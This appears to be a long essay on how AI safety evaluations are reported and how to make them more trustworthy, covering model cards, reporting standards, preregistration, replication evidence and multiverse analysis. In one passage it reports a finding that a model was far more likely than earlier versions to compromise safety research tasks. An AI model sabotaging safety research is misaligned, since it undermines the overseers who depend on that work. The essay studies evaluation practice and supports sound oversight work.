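The knowledge test alone doesn't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, although GPT-4o was far more willing to help. If its safeguards failed, o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the willingness test alone doesn't show that difference. The researchers had no access to the pre-mitigation models, so they used knowledge scores as a substitute for testing those versions.

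They also found that developers usually reported results only with safeguards or only without them. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and had published no results with safeguards on. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

That comparison is now out of date, and at least one developer reports in more detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. For a test of covert influence campaigns, it used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. The card separately assesses the production safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Because these are different systems, readers have to match each score to the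 right one. For example, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the agent tests, but its refusal rate there isn't the one a customer would see with the production safeguards on.

Results from before mitigation matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and retrain them to remove the safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety sections of these models' cards often give only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without saying how the developer tested the model or which attacks got past its safeguards.

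### Two critiques of developers' reports

A developer can disclose a result and still present it misleadingly. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a review by a security and safety center at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The reviewers compared the 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

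The reviewers' main criticism is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depend on Anthropic's internal test programs, large computing budgets or settings that its public service doesn't offer. They also argue that the card plays down declines in safety. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding in the card, but under what the reviewers call a reassuring headline. Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so its readers can't tell whether the risk rose from very low to low or from moderate to high.

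The reviewers found similar problems in the other companies' cards, and credited Anthropic with saying more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compare with others. But they noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, and had added a safeguard that lowers performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Outside testers could also mistake the effect of such a safeguard for a limit of the model.

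A year earlier, Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, made a different criticism, that companies published results without explaining why those results indicated safety. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but concluded that the model was still below its threshold for high risk. It may have had good reasons, but it didn't give them or say what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model with human experts.

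Stein-Perlman also argues that weak testing makes models look less dangerous than they are. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's, though Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

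No commenter on the post said they were replying for any of the three companies. One defended Anthropic's high thresholds for danger, arguing that models do much better on short tests than on real work, which requires long-term memory. That is a plausible reason to discount a high score, but Stein-Perlman's complaint was that the companies hadn't given such reasons themselves.

### What the reporting standards require

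Researchers have proposed several standards for filling these gaps. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, written in consultation with 23 experts from companies, government, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test is relevant to, with an example question;
- how the test works and who or what grades it;
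- which model version the developer tested, with which safeguards, prompts and tools;
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how human experts or another comparison group performed;
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed that conclusion.

Developers can withhold dangerous details if an independent party sees them and vouches for them in the report.

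*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to report who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also asks them to state their assumptions and limitations and to justify their choices. The researchers scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 0.86, but it was only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on that last topic, so their readers can't judge whether an evaluator had a reason to please the developer.

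Evaluation Cards gather information that is already public and show what is missing. (*EvalCards*, by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), proposes a separate, shorter summary format.) To be reproducible, a result on a static benchmark needs at least the temperature and maximum response length, and a result on an agent benchmark also needs the scaffold, the plan for the evaluation and its limits. Reuel and colleagues found that no agent result in their collection included the plan or the limits. In 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with results from both the developer and an outside party, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers 0.0%.

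The 0.0% doesn't prove that developers never publish these settings, because a field also counts as missing if the collection process failed to capture it. Either way, anyone using the database would have to look for the settings elsewhere.

All three proposals measure how well evaluators report a test, not how well they ran it. An evaluator who admits that nobody reviewed the work and explains why can still get full marks for review on an audit card.

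### Three developers' reports against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed at the time. At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as the criteria for human graders and those for automatic graders.

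| Report | Criteria at least partly met on its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Each of 16 of the 23 criteria was at least partly met by at least one report, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

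Reed and colleagues usually had two people score each test independently, then settled disagreements as a group. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them. The audit of twelve papers didn't offer a similar chance to reply.

A change in a benchmark's format can hide a growing risk. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version that requires finding every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model was more capable. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and it couldn't have known that it was departing from the recommended method because SecureBio published its recommendation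 only after the o3 report came out.

Experts can disagree about whether a developer has explained a benchmark change well enough. McCaslin and colleagues write that developers sometimes modify published benchmarks significantly without clearly explaining the changes in their model reports. They cite ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions for o3. Yet Reed and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on STREAM, say OpenAI explained that change very clearly in the o3 report. ProtocolQA is therefore poor evidence that developers hide their modifications.

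### Fixed environments and released logs

A checklist still relies on someone remembering what they did. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that the scaffold itself write a manifest at the end of every run. This file would list the run's settings, including the environment's digest, the scaffold and grader versions, the number of tasks and the date. They wrote patches of about 30 lines each that add this to two open-source agent programs. A leaderboard could then require a manifest with every submission.

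Epoch keeps a public record of how it runs SWE-bench Verified. It names the version of the benchmark behind its environment images, gives its own setup a version number, keeps a dated list of changes and publishes logs of its runs. In February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Without the public record, someone comparing scores from January and March could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

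The model can change while the environment stays pinned, because a company can attach an existing model name to a new version. This is why the manifest includes a date. Even a downloadable model can behave differently depending on who runs it. Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosting services, and the same model's score varied between services because some cut responses short or returned errors. One service never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels, and a tester who reported "high reasoning effort" would have been wrong without knowing it.

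Logs can reveal errors that a list of settings can't, as when Gringras found a scoring bug by reading the models' responses. But developers can't safely publish every log, because the log of a bioweapons test may contain the information that the safeguards protect. STREAM's approach of having an independent party check the sensitive details is a reasonable compromise, as long as that party can publish an unfavorable conclusion.

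### What disclosure can't show

A complete manifest would let others reproduce a benchmark score, but it wouldn't fix broken tasks. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. For example, some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, the top-scoring model passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

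Developers also choose which events to report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns of pressure to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness. The paper recommends that outside evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and that developers be unable to block them. METR's Frontier Risk Report is a precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared nonpublic information for it without requiring approval of the text. The paper concedes that more detail could make companies less willing to take part.

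Selection among runs is harder to detect because every published detail can be accurate. Suppose a developer runs a safety test with five configurations, saves a complete manifest for each and publishes only the safest-looking result. The report could score 1 on all five fields of the audit, and anyone could rerun the test from its digest. But the manifest has no field for other configurations tried, so readers couldn't account for the selection. They would learn of the other four only if an outsider had seen the developer's records or the developer had filed its plan before testing.

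## Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration helps readers detect selective reporting by putting the researchers' plan on record before there are any results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and, before anyone knows the results, agrees to publish the study. Medicine and psychology have used these procedures long enough that there is some evidence on whether they work.

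### How preregistration works

1. The researchers write down their hypotheses, the data they will collect, the rules for excluding data, the main measure and the analysis. They also state what result would count against each hypothesis.
2. They upload the plan to a registry such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date and preserves that version. They can usually keep it private until they publish.
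3. They collect the data and run the planned analysis.
4. In the paper, they link to the plan, report every planned analysis, explain any changes and label everything else as exploratory.

Researchers can still change their plans after preregistering, but readers can then see the change, as with the keyword grader in Gringras's scaffold study.

A preregistered plan doesn't make a lenient test strict. In the earlier invented example, committing to one configuration with three seeds lowers an unsafe method's chance of a false pass from about 75% to 24%, which is still high. A plan also doesn't fix a bad measure, such as the ComtradeBench grader that never checked the agents' records.

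### What a registered report adds

The journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013. Researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the methods can answer it, and they can request changes before the study is run. If they are satisfied, the journal accepts the article in principle.

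The researchers then do the study and submit the finished article. Reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the data support the conclusions. The journal can still reject the article for departing from the plan or failing a quality check, but not for a negative result.

That promise addresses a problem that preregistration alone does not solve. Suppose twenty teams each preregister an honest test of a different useless method, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one team will get a positive result. If journals publish only positive results, readers will see just that team's carefully planned study and its false result.

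| Problem | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the measure or exclusions after seeing results | visible to readers who check the plan | reviewers check before publication |
| Weak design | no check | reviewers can request changes before the study |
| Journals rejecting negative results | no effect | the journal has already agreed to publish |
| A team abandoning a disappointing study | the plan leaves a trace once it is public | the journal knows that the study exists |
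| Tuning during unreported pilot runs | hidden unless the plan records it | hidden unless the plan records it |

### What the replication projects found

Psychologists adopted these procedures after many published findings failed to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempt to repeat 100 studies from three leading psychology journals, using the original materials and samples large enough to detect the original effects. Vaccaro (2026) reports in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and that the replication effects were about half as large.

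Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe similar trouble in cancer biology, where an eight-year project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team completed only 50, partly because none of the papers described its methods fully enough to follow. In those 50, the effects were 85% smaller on average than in the originals.

The latest large project is SCORE, which involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covers 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers checked the replication plans in advance. The replications had significant results in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or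 about 49% when each paper counts equally.

Correlation measures how closely two things are related, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two things have in common, so the typical share fell from about 6% to 1%.

The projects covered different fields and chose their claims differently, so the rise from 36% to 55% does not show progress. Some decline is also expected in any such project. SCORE repeated only positive results, and results selected for being positive will include some lucky ones, even if every researcher was honest.

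The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applies thirteen definitions, which give rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A team that wanted to defend or attack social science could have published only the rate that suited it. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't provide enough information to tell whether the finding replicated. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias gave estimates much closer to the replication's, but still detected an effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs. Many of the original effects therefore probably exist but are much smaller than reported.

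### Do the reforms work?

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) provides striking evidence for registered reports. It examines the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

Selective publication would produce this gap, but so would differences in which studies use the format. Many early registered reports repeated older studies that people already doubted. Researchers may also prefer a registered report when they expect a negative result, since an ordinary journal might reject it. These choices could explain part of the gap, but I doubt they explain all of it, because a 96% success rate is implausibly high for honest tests of uncertain hypotheses.

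Medicine offers a comparison in which researchers had less choice. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large, publicly funded heart disease trials published before and after that year. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 trials published afterward, all of which had registered their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Twelve of the 25 found a benefit on another heart-related measure, which a team without a registered outcome could have presented as the main one.

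Registration became standard for these trials, so the drop can't come from careful teams choosing to register. But other things changed over the same decades. For example, ordinary heart treatment improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Fifty-five trials are too few to separate these causes cleanly.

How much detail researchers register seems to matter. In economics, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials for an excess of results just past the threshold for significance. Registration by itself made no clear difference, but the excess was smaller in trials that had also filed a detailed analysis plan. A team that registers only "we will measure safety" can still choose the measure later. Economists who write detailed plans may also be more careful, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in psychology.

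A 2024 comparison by van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. It found similar shares of positive results and similar effect sizes in the two groups, though the preregistered studies had larger samples. Vaccaro wrongly cites this comparison as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. One possible explanation for both this result and the 44% is that much of the distortion comes from journals' preference for positive findings, which only registered reports remove.

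Another paper that seemed to support the reforms is now weak evidence for them. Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported that four laboratories using preregistration, large samples and open methods had replicated 86% of their new discoveries. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The individual experiments were preregistered, but the analysis behind the main claim was not, although the paper said it was. The 86% figure may still be correct, but the project had no comparison group working without these practices, so it couldn't show that the practices caused the high rate.

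#### Unreported departures from the plan

Preregistration works only if authors report their changes or readers look for them. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 early preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. The departures mostly concerned sample size, exclusions and statistical analysis. Some were probably improvements, but a reader who trusted the journal's preregistration badge would not have known about them.

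*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), a newer check of the same journal, reports on 67 teams that reanalyzed 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. The teams fully reproduced the results in 58.2% of reanalyses that started from the original authors' final dataset, but in only 28.4% of those that started from the raw data. The hard part was reconstructing how the original authors had cleaned the data, applied exclusions and built their variables, which suggests that plans need the most detail about these steps. For an agent test, the equivalent steps are deciding which runs to drop and how to turn a transcript into a score.

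### Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents

Horton and colleagues, quoted by Vaccaro, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because the expense of recruiting people used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. A researcher running 30-second experiments could try 120 versions in an hour.

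Vaccaro is concerned with behavioral experiments, such as testing how language models play economic games. She considers ordinary benchmarks less of a problem because their test sets and metrics are fixed. This seems to understate the problem for safety benchmarks, where testers also choose the scaffold, the attacks and the grader.

The template asks researchers to record, before collecting data:

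- the exact model version, settings such as temperature, limits on tokens and retries, and the date of access;
- the full text of every prompt;
- the main measure, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result;
- the version and prompt of any model that grades responses, and how to handle disagreement between graders;
- what to do with refusals and malformed answers;
- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory.

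The most useful field in a preregistration covers pilot tests. In it, researchers state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether the early results influenced the hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts and registering the fifteenth is a normal way to develop an experiment, but they may have kept the fifteenth because it happened to produce the expected result.

Some defenders of current practice argue that publishing code is enough, since anyone can rerun an AI experiment cheaply. Vaccaro points out that rerunning the published code repeats only the version that worked. The code doesn't reveal the other fourteen prompts, and busy reviewers are unlikely to look for alternatives.

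The template allows plans that depend on early results, provided that teams state the rule before seeing those results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the team will use harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Teams can also explore freely and report surprises, as long as they label them exploratory. A surprising result can then become the hypothesis of a new plan.

Under Vaccaro's proposal, researchers who want to show that a result holds across several models must name all of them in advance and report the results for each. Otherwise, a team could test six models and present only the three that agreed as proof of generality. These rules are sensible, but Vaccaro doesn't test whether they reduce false findings.

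### Plans written after private pilot runs

A team could run hundreds of pilot tests in private, register the configuration that worked and then "confirm" it. Confirming a result in a study of people would at least require new participants, but a team testing a language model could rerun the same tasks on the same model and get nearly the same answers. A record of pilot tests helps if the team is honest. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can lie, but argues that a false statement on record makes lying riskier.

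Readers also need to know that the plan came before the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, had a registered plan and lists its departures from it, which is good practice. It says that the registry dated the plan before the manuscript was posted online, but that would be true whether the plan came before or after the analysis.

Testing on new cases gives better protection. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalized content, the researchers used cases they had already examined only for diagnosis. They fixed a separate test set, the evaluator and the scoring rules, capped the number of changes to the system, and kept all failed attempts. Once they had seen the test set, they could not tune the system on it and still present it as independent evidence.

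*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes waiting for a new model instead. Researchers develop their test on current models, register it and run it on the first eligible model released afterward, so they can't tune the prompt on that model beforehand. The plan must define eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition.

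To test this protocol, they used two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated (presumably none, since they predate public chatbots). The other was how often a person ate fewer calories on the second of two days, using 100 pairs of food diary entries (about half the time). They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a result as a false effect if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

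A combination that produced a false effect on one model usually did not produce one on the next. This happened in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% overall. A preregistered test of the protocol itself used Grok 4.20, which came out six days after the plan. Of the seven combinations that had produced false effects on the last model before the plan, only one did so on Grok 4.20.

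The low bar for a false effect probably explains part of this success. A model that answered the diary question by coin flip would have about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times in 100. Many of the false effects may therefore have been luck, which any fresh data would have exposed. The low bar also limits what the protocol can do. Across both questions, 5 of the 22 combinations produced a false effect on Grok 4.20, so a researcher who had registered one at random would have had a 23% chance of a false finding.

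The study also shows how a plan lets readers check departures from it. The seven false effects came from GPT-5.4, which wasn't on the plan's list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and say it doesn't affect the confirmatory analysis, but it does affect the "six out of seven", because the choice of earlier model determines which combinations count. Their published results show that using the previous model, GPT-5.3 Chat, would have given five out of five, so adding GPT-5.4 made the protocol look slightly worse.

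Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model. The protocol suits claims about a method, such as a defense against prompt injection that should work on many models. But a developer can't use it to check whether the model it wants to release this week is safe. That requires tasks and attacks that nobody used while tuning the model or the test.

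### Registering a company's safety tests

A developer's report usually ends with a decision, such as that a model doesn't need stronger safeguards. The developer can register the rule for that decision even if it must keep the test questions secret. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has a criterion for this. At minimum, the report must state what evidence would have changed the conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside party.

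McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Before testing, a developer tells the British and American government AI institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. When the results arrive, the institutes can apply the rule themselves, and the developer can't decide afterward that beating experts doesn't matter.

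None of the three developers' reports that Reed and colleagues checked met this criterion, which also has a loophole. The criterion only requires a report to state whether the developer preregistered, so on a literal reading, a report can earn full credit by saying that the developer did not.

A developer could also register a threshold so high that no model would reach it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors be able to define the measures and criteria themselves instead of checking the ones a company has selected. It adds that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. An auditor who holds the registered plan could at least ask for every result the company promised in it.

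*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a fuller procedure for evaluating any AI system. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The team registers its plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase. It files a final report at the end of the sixth, explaining every departure from the plan.

PREP-Eval puts pilot tests after registration, whereas Vaccaro asks for a record of pilots run before it. A team that follows PREP-Eval documents what it changes after registering, which makes the development process easier to see, but the plan may change a great deal before the main test. A good compromise would be to register twice, once before the pilots and again before the main test.

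Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback can discourage people from registering a study they have already finished. If a reviewer requires even a small change to the plan, the data already collected will no longer match it. Registered reports have the same advantage, which doesn't depend on researchers being honest about pilot runs.

Five of PREP-Eval's six worked examples apply the procedure retroactively to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. They show that the forms can describe many kinds of evaluation, but not that filling them in beforehand changes what teams report. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute says it uses preregistration to speed up its work while maintaining quality, so at least one major evaluator finds it practical.

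Reporting standards can't replace preregistration or registered reports. Evaluation Cards have no fields for pilot runs or commitments made before testing. Reuel and colleagues left these out because published reports rarely contain them, and they expect preregistration to cover them.

### The machine learning workshops

Machine learning researchers have tried something close to registered reports. Workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 invited proposals without results. Reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance.

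The format didn't spread. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe the workshops as small, with few submissions compared with the main conference, and wrote in 2025 that AI research venues did not require preregistration. They also cite a survey in which researchers who had tried preregistration recommended it but said it could add stress and lengthen projects. Those drawbacks are harder to accept in a field where a competing team may publish first, and a workshop paper offers little reward in return. The low turnout is better evidence of these incentives than of whether the format produces more reliable results.

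### A sample plan

The hypothetical plan below tests the claim that a new method, A, is safer than PPO-Lagrangian. A Lagrangian method steers its average cost toward a target, so two good methods may have nearly the same average. The plan therefore defines "safer" as having fewer episodes over the cost limit.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Environment | one named release of Safety-Gymnasium; level 1 of Goal and Button, each with the Point and Car robots; standard sensors, obstacles and 1,000-step episodes |
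| New tasks | the team has not used the two Car tasks while developing A |
| Permitted changes | only repairs to faults that stop runs or miscount reward or cost, applied to both methods |
| Cost limit | 25 per episode, without discounting; both methods train toward a target of 20 |
| Tuning budget | 20 settings per method on each task, with two seeds per setting |
| Choice of setting | the highest average reward among settings with an average cost of 25 or less; if none qualifies, the lowest cost |
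| Final runs | 20 new seeds per method on each task, 10 million steps, last checkpoint, 100 test episodes per policy |
| Exclusions | only runs that a hardware failure interrupts, which the team restarts with the same seed; a run that fails to learn still counts |
| Earlier work | the number of versions of A tried so far, and the results of each |

The team will claim that A is safer only if all of these hold on every task:

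- The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for A's average cost is below 25.
- A has a smaller share of episodes over 25 than PPO-Lagrangian, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.
- A's average reward is at least 90% of PPO-Lagrangian's.

If any condition fails, the team will report that the test did not support the claim and publish all the results.

#### Why the plan sets these numbers

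The confidence interval makes the cost condition much stricter than requiring an average below 25. The table shows how often a method would meet the cost condition on one task if costs vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5, as in the earlier example.

| True average cost | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20 | over 99% |
| 22 | about 83% |
| 25 | 5% |
| 27 | under 0.1% |

Both methods train toward 20 because a method that trained toward 25 would usually fail. Its interval would extend above the limit even if it hit its target exactly. The test is strict enough that a safe method can also fail. A method with a true cost of 22 is safe by this standard, but its chance of passing on all four tasks is only about 0.83⁴, or 47%. A failed test would therefore not show that A is unsafe.

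The condition on reward stops A from winning by doing very little. The tuning budget gives PPO-Lagrangian the same number of attempts as A, and the new seeds keep lucky tuning runs from counting toward either method's final result. The plan takes 480 training runs, 320 of them for tuning. If that is too many, a team could test fewer tasks and make a narrower claim. Cutting only the baseline's tuning would also reduce the number of runs, but it would unfairly give A more attempts than PPO-Lagrangian.

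#### When the plan has to change

This plan commits the team only to how it will run the one comparison that it presents as evidence. The team may have tried fifty versions of A and abandoned most of them, and it can keep experimenting after the test. Researchers often object that real research proceeds by trial and error, but the plan doesn't restrict that work.

Bugs are a more serious problem because they often turn up halfway through the study. If the team discovers, for example, that the program fails to count some collisions, it should fix the bug, rerun every affected policy for both methods, and report the results from before and after the fix. To avoid looking for bugs only in results it dislikes, the team could commit to inspecting the same number of runs from each method before anyone compares the methods.

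A company can also disrupt a test of language-model agents by withdrawing the model or updating it without changing its name. In its plan, the team can name a replacement or commit to stopping and publishing whatever it has finished. Vaccaro also recommends saving every input and output, so that others can examine the original behavior after the model is no longer available.

#### Adapting the plan to a language-model agent

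For a language-model agent, the plan would fix the model version, scaffold, prompts, attacks and grader instead of the robots and training settings, and would also need to justify the number of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends registering the categories of harm, the lowest rate of harm the test should detect, the sampling method and the decision rule.

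If an agent causes harm with probability p in each independent test, the chance of seeing no harm in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a harm rate of 1% has a 76% chance of causing no harm in 27 tests. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 tests, or about 3,000 if the harm rate is 0.1%.

Those numbers assume that each test gives new information, but many benchmarks reuse a few templates with small changes. Kaur's rough correction multiplies the required number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is how strongly the results within a template agree, from 0 to 1. With ten tests per template and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 299 tests become about 570. A team that works this out beforehand may find that its budget doesn't cover enough tests to support the claim it hoped to make, and can register a more modest one instead.

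Even a well-designed plan covers only the choices its authors made. Another team might reasonably have set the cost limit at 15 or used a different grader, and reached the opposite conclusion. To address this, Vaccaro says researchers can register a set of reasonable versions, along with a rule for combining the results.

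## Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run a study under every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on a choice that researchers could easily have made differently.

### How the method works

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalyzed two surveys from a 2013 psychology paper. It had reported that single women were less religious on the fertile days of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. For the first survey, of 275 women, the team worked through these steps:

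1. List the choices. Turning the answers into data involved five: which days count as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counts as single, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates.
2. List the defensible options for each choice. Where possible, the team took these from the original researchers' other papers. The 2013 paper had counted days 7 to 14 as fertile, for example, but a 2012 paper had counted days 9 to 17. This gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations.
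3. Remove combinations that contradict themselves. A woman's cycle length could come from her reported dates or from her own estimate, and it made no sense to use one to predict her next period and the other to decide whether her cycle was irregular. Removing these left 120 combinations.
4. Run the same statistical test on each remaining combination.
5. Report all the results.

The 2013 paper reported a significant result for this survey, with a p-value of 0.012. Only 7 of the 120 combinations, or 6%, gave a significant result. If fertility had no effect, about 5% would be significant on average.

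The results of the second survey, of 502 women, were less clear. The effect on religiosity was significant in 88 of 210 combinations, so the team looked at which choices made the difference. One was how to classify women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. When the team counted these women as being in relationships, most results were not significant.

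A clearer survey question would have removed that choice and cut the first multiverse from 120 combinations to 40. For Steegen and colleagues, one of the method's main uses is to show researchers which measurements they need to improve. Similarly, a safety benchmark that defines harm precisely leaves testers fewer ways to grade the same action.

### Reading a specification curve

Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, developed the specification curve, the kind of plot that Gringras used. The plot shows the results in order above a grid with a row for each option. The marks below each result show which combination of options produced it.

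The table is a tiny invented curve with four combinations. The result is method A's lead over method B in reward.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead | −6 | −2 | +3 | +9 |
| Default sensor | ● | ● | | |
| Sharper sensor | | | ● | ● |
| All obstacles | ● | | ● | |
| Fewer obstacles | | ● | | ● |

The results cross zero halfway along, where the marks below show a change of sensor. Both results with the default sensor are negative and both with the sharper sensor are positive, so the winning method depends on the sensor. Removing obstacles increases A's lead but never changes the winner.

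The curve shows how often a result holds across the listed specifications, not how likely it is to be true. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result is the one most likely to be correct. But the specifications often share the same data, and some may be better justified than others. In Gringras's scaffold study, map-reduce made safe answers less likely in 249 of 256 specifications. The finding therefore holds under nearly all of the listed choices, but that doesn't mean it has a 97% chance of being true.

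### Optimizers and batch sizes

Machine learning researchers adopted the method a few years later. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) applied it to a dispute about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. An earlier paper had found that a simple optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, beat the popular Adam optimizer. Two later papers also tuned epsilon, a tiny constant that Adam uses to avoid numerical problems, and found that SGD's advantage disappeared.

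One setting where Adam does better than SGD refutes the claim that SGD always performs better, but it doesn't show which optimizer performs better more generally. Bell and colleagues therefore compared the two at 96 combinations of epsilon and the learning rate, using one type of network and one set of images. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, and Adam did better at rates below about 0.001. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between them, and epsilon for almost none.

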